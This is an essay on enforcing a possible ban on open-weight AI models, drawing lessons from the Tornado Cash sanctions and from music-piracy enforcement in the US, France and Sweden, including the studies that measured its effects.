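An open-weight model resembles Tornado Cash after 2020 because its developer has permanently given up control. But the appeals court's reasoning would not fully apply, because a downloaded copy of Qwen is easier to call property. The person who has the copy can delete it or refuse to share it. The government would still have to show that a foreigner has an interest in the copy, perhaps through copyright, and deal with IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Congress could avoid these problems by banning the use of particular models.

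Enforcing the law against AI users would be harder than enforcing the Tornado Cash sanctions. Everybody who used Tornado Cash left a permanent entry in a public record. The entries did not include names, but an exchange that had checked a customer's identity could often give the name to the police. Someone who runs a model on a laptop leaves no entry that outsiders can see. A government could not count these users, so it could not tell whether its ban had reduced use by 72% or by 2%.

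Each person who stopped using the mixer also made it a little less private for those who remained, so scaring off cautious users made it less useful to criminals. An AI model works equally well however many people run it, so attackers would lose almost nothing if everyone else stopped.

Every payment through the mixer depended on a block builder, whereas someone who runs a model on a private machine needs no one's cooperation after downloading it. Many people run the largest open models on rented computers, so pressure on cloud hosts could make those models slower or more expensive to use, much as pressure on builders delayed the mixer's payments. But customers need only one host that refuses to comply, and that host can be in another country.

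## Lawsuits and warnings against people who shared music files

Between 2003 and 2008, American record companies sued tens of thousands of people for sharing music online. The Treasury never pursued ordinary users of Tornado Cash on that scale. In 2009, France and Sweden passed laws aimed at people who shared files. Economists measured what happened to file sharing and music sales, so there is unusually good evidence of how millions of people respond to a small risk of punishment.

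### The American lawsuits

Programs such as Kazaa let people copy music directly from each other's computers. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major labels, first sued the companies behind these programs. New programs kept replacing the ones that closed, so in 2003 the association began suing users.

The RIAA went after people who offered songs to others, because anyone could see what they were offering. EFF (2008) describes how investigators ran the same software as everybody else, searched for the labels' songs and noted the internet addresses of the computers offering them. Only the internet provider knew which customer had which address. At first the RIAA got names with a special subpoena that needed no judge's approval. In December 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that this subpoena didn't cover files on customers' own computers. From then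 on the labels had to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make the provider identify the customer.

The RIAA announced the first 261 lawsuits on 8 September 2003. The total passed 16,000 by the end of 2005 and eventually exceeded 35,000, according to Yale Law & Technology's *Why the Recording Industry Really Stopped Suing Its Customers*. Law Journal Newsletters' *RIAA Sues More U.S. File Sharers As Study Shows Infringement In Decline* (2004) reports 437 early settlements of about $3,000 each. Later settlements were as high as $11,000. Few people fought the lawsuits, because hiring a lawyer usually cost more than settling.

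Jammie Thomas, a single mother in Minnesota, was the first to take a case to trial. In October 2007 a jury ordered her to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge granted a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions, and in 2009 a second jury awarded $1.92 million, or $80,000 a song. After a third trial, an appeals court restored the original $222,000 in 2012. Another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a Boston student, to pay $675,000 for sharing 30 songs.

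These awards made headlines, but the risk to a typical sharer was tiny. EFF cites an estimate that more than 20 million Americans used file-sharing software in early 2004. If the RIAA sued 7,000 of them a year and each paid $3,000, the expected cost of sharing was

(7,000 / 20,000,000) × $3,000 ≈ $1 a year

which was roughly the price of one song on iTunes. People who offered thousands of songs faced a higher risk, because investigators looked for them.

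In December 2008 the RIAA said it had stopped bringing new mass lawsuits and would ask internet providers to warn their customers instead. The lawsuits had brought it years of bad publicity, and a Sony executive had called them a "money pit". The settlement figure in Techdirt's *RIAA Spent $17.6 Million In Lawsuits… To Get $391,000 In Settlements?* (2010), often quoted as proof that the lawsuits wasted money, can't be the income from the whole campaign, because it equals only about 130 settlements of $3,000.

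### How people responded to the lawsuits

File sharing fell at first. The research firm NPD, which monitored 40,000 people, estimated that Americans acquired 852 million music files in April 2003 and 655 million in June (CNN Money, 2003). The RIAA had won an early court ruling in April and announced in late June that it planned to sue users, so fear of being sued may explain some of the drop. Another possible cause is that students leave their fast campus connections in early summer.

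Surveys suggested an even larger effect. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in March 2003 to 14% at the end of that year. Some people had probably kept downloading but stopped admitting it. A few months later, Pew estimated from its polling that about 17 million people had given up downloading music. A third of those who said they had given it up blamed the lawsuits.

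Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, avoided this problem by tracking what 2,056 Kazaa users did for a year from March 2003. The users were chosen from 6,000 of the most active. Most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%. Most lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third of the original level, according to the passages quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012). After the appeals court made it harder to identify sharers, those who remained on Kazaa used it more often.

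NPD had concluded that the threats mainly affected light users. According to The Register, the average number of files per downloading household rose from 59 to 63 between April and June 2003, which suggests that casual downloaders had dropped out. This is compatible with the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues because NPD counted downloads, while they counted files on offer. The RIAA sued people for offering files, so heavy users could reduce their risk by emptying their shared folders and still keep downloading.

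The researchers also could not rule out that people had moved from Kazaa to other networks. Plenty of music remained available, and EFF cites measurements showing that traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. Some people began to swap files through encrypted networks of friends, which investigators could not easily join, or copied each other's CDs.

The RIAA had a better argument that its lawsuits worked than its critics usually admit. It told Intellectual Property Watch that the number of American households sharing music had risen only from 6.9 million to 7.8 million while the number with broadband had more than doubled (*Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation*, 2008). The share of broadband households that shared music therefore fell by more than 40%. The lawsuits may have caused some of this drop, but households that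 got broadband later may also have been less interested in file sharing.

### France's three warnings

France tried a gentler approach under a 2009 law. An agency called HADOPI collected reports of illegal sharing from copyright owners. It emailed the account holder after the first report and sent a registered letter after the second. After a third report within a year, it could refer the case to a court.

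The original law would have let the agency cut off people's internet access. The Constitutional Council rejected this in June 2009, and parliament gave the power to judges instead. An account holder who had failed to secure a connection against illegal sharing then risked a fine of up to €1,500 and a month without internet access.

Very few people got that far. By the summer of 2012, the agency had sent about 1.15 million first warnings and 103,000 second ones. About 340 accounts had reached the third stage, and prosecutors had received 14 cases, one for every 82,000 first warnings. Supporters took the small numbers as a sign that warnings worked, but the agency also lost track of people who switched to a streaming site or a VPN. In July 2013 the government abolished disconnection for failing to secure a connection. A court had ordered only one disconnection, for 15 days, and it apparently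 never took effect. The warnings continued. HADOPI later merged with the broadcasting regulator to form Arcom, according to a French Senate report.

In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) tested whether the law made people buy more music. They compared the four major labels' iTunes sales in France with those in the UK, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales had followed the same trend as the other countries' until spring 2009, when the debate over the law was widely covered in the news. Afterwards, the labels sold an average of 491,000 songs a week in France. If French sales had stayed on the same trend as the others, the average would have been about 401,000, so the estimated increase was 22.5%.

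The increase was 30% for rap and hip hop, which people pirated most, and 7% for classical, folk, Christian music and jazz, which they pirated least. This pattern fits a fall in piracy, although the differences between genres could be due to chance. The agency sent no warnings until September 2010 and nobody suffered a penalty during the study, so any effect must have come from what people had heard about the law and, later, from the agency's advertising for legal services.

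The legal scholar Rebecca Giblin argued that the iPhone was a more likely cause of the growth in French iTunes sales than the HADOPI law. Techdirt's *Does The 'Three Strikes' Approach Work, In Any Sense?* (2013) quotes her finding that those sales matched searches for "iPhone" far better than searches for "HADOPI". Danaher and colleagues had looked at ownership of Apple devices and found that it grew about as fast in France as in the comparison countries, and fastest in Spain, where music sales did not take off. This answers Giblin's objection fairly well, because a popular phone should have raised sales in the other countries too. Still, the study covers only one country with such a law, and the record companies' international federation paid Danaher to present the results, though not to do the research.

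Higher sales don't show that most pirates stopped. HADOPI monitored only peer-to-peer networks, not illegal streaming sites. La Quadrature du Net's *Studies on file sharing*, compiled by a group that opposed the law, cites a 2010 survey in which barely 15% of people on peer-to-peer networks stopped using them. Two thirds of those who quit moved to other illegal sources, so only about 5% of the original users gave up piracy. Monica H (2015), in *Giblin(2014) Evaluating Graduated Response*, writes that France Telecom reportedly saw streaming and encrypted traffic rise sharply soon after the law took effect.

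### Sweden's six months of caution

On 1 April 2009 Sweden began letting copyright owners ask a court for the name behind an internet address. Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% that day. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time. It found that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months.

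Piracy must have fallen by more than 16%, because much internet traffic was lawful. If piracy made up half of all traffic, as the economists assumed in an earlier version of their paper, then piracy fell by 16% / 0.5 = 32%.

That version, Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, gives estimates for each quarter:

| 2009 | Internet traffic | Sales of CDs and other physical music | Digital music sales |
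|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | −22.5% | +31% | +23% |
| July to September | −14% | +23% | +83% |
| October to December | −1.5% | +9% | +100% |

The estimates show the fear wearing off, although they are imprecise and the last figures for traffic and physical sales could easily be chance. By the end of the year no provider had handed over a name under the new law, because every case was still under appeal. Several providers had also promised to delete the records that linked addresses to customers. The final paper attributes the fading to this weak enforcement.

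People seem to have acted on a guess about their chance of being caught (p in the deterrence formula) and revised it as they learned more. Kazaa's remaining users had also revised their guess when the American court ruling made them harder to identify. If a government announces a ban on an AI model, use might therefore fall sharply in the first weeks, and the government might conclude too early that the ban works.

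Only digital sales kept growing after piracy recovered, and at about a sixth of the Swedish music market, they were too small to keep total sales up. The economists think the law pushed people to try services such as Spotify, which they then kept using, but Spotify is Swedish and might have grown faster at home anyway. In a 2010 survey of people who had reduced their file sharing, 56% named Spotify as a reason and 34% named the law.

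### Privacy and wrongful accusations

An internet address identifies whoever pays for the connection, who may not be the person who used it. The RIAA sued Sarah Ward, a grandmother accused of sharing rap music through Kazaa, which did not run on her Macintosh. It also sued Gertrude Walton, who had died months earlier. It dropped both cases, but other people who had shared nothing may have paid $3,000 to settle because proving their innocence would have cost more. Nobody knows how common such mistakes were, and these examples were collected by EFF, which campaigned against the lawsuits.

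Some of the mistakes came from software. In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington showed that copyright owners' automated systems had sent infringement notices to networked printers.

France punished the account holder for not securing the connection, so it didn't have to prove who had shared a file. The first person convicted, in 2012, was fined €150 even though his wife said she had downloaded the songs. A similar rule for AI would hold a landlord responsible for a model that a lodger downloaded on the landlord's connection.

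Subpoenas issued without a judge were also open to abuse. Titan Media, a pornography company, used them to find people who had allegedly shared its films, then offered them a choice between buying the films and being named in a lawsuit. Requiring companies to go through a court made this kind of abuse harder. In 2024 the European Union's highest court allowed the French agency to match internet addresses with names, but only with safeguards that keep it from building a detailed picture of a person's private life.

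### When the lawful product is cheap

Music piracy declined in many countries as streaming spread. Spotify offered a huge catalogue for about $10 a month, or free with advertisements, and was easier to use than a file-sharing network. The lawsuits had ended by the time Spotify reached the United States in 2011, so they can't explain much of the later decline there.

*Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020) reviews studies of how much lawful supply alone reduces piracy of television and film. When the American network ABC put its programmes on the free streaming service Hulu, piracy of those programmes fell by 25%, the largest effect in the review. In another study, a telecoms company gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to a film and television service. They watched more lawful video but used BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing system, as much as before. Even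 among households whose tastes best matched the catalogue, the chance of using BitTorrent fell by only 18%.

When the network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes, piracy of them rose by 12%, but it fell by only 7 to 8% when they came back. Some viewers had learned to pirate and saw no reason to stop. A government that plans to ban a popular AI model should therefore ensure that people have a good lawful substitute before the ban begins. Penalties may then persuade them to try it, and some will keep using it even if they stop fearing punishment, as seems to have happened with digital music in Sweden.

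Music could become free for listeners because advertisers paid for it. Consumers can get free chatbots in a similar way, but a business that sends a model millions of requests has to pay for the computing. Chinese models are popular with American companies partly because they are cheap. For such a business, the lawful substitute would probably have to be another open model that it can run on rented computers at a similar price. With that substitute available, the business would gain so little by breaking a ban that even a small chance of a fine could deter it.

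This works only if the cheap substitute is about as good. A lawful copy of a song is the same as a pirated one, but two AI models can differ in what they can do and which requests they refuse, so an attacker gains nothing from a cheaper model that refuses to help.
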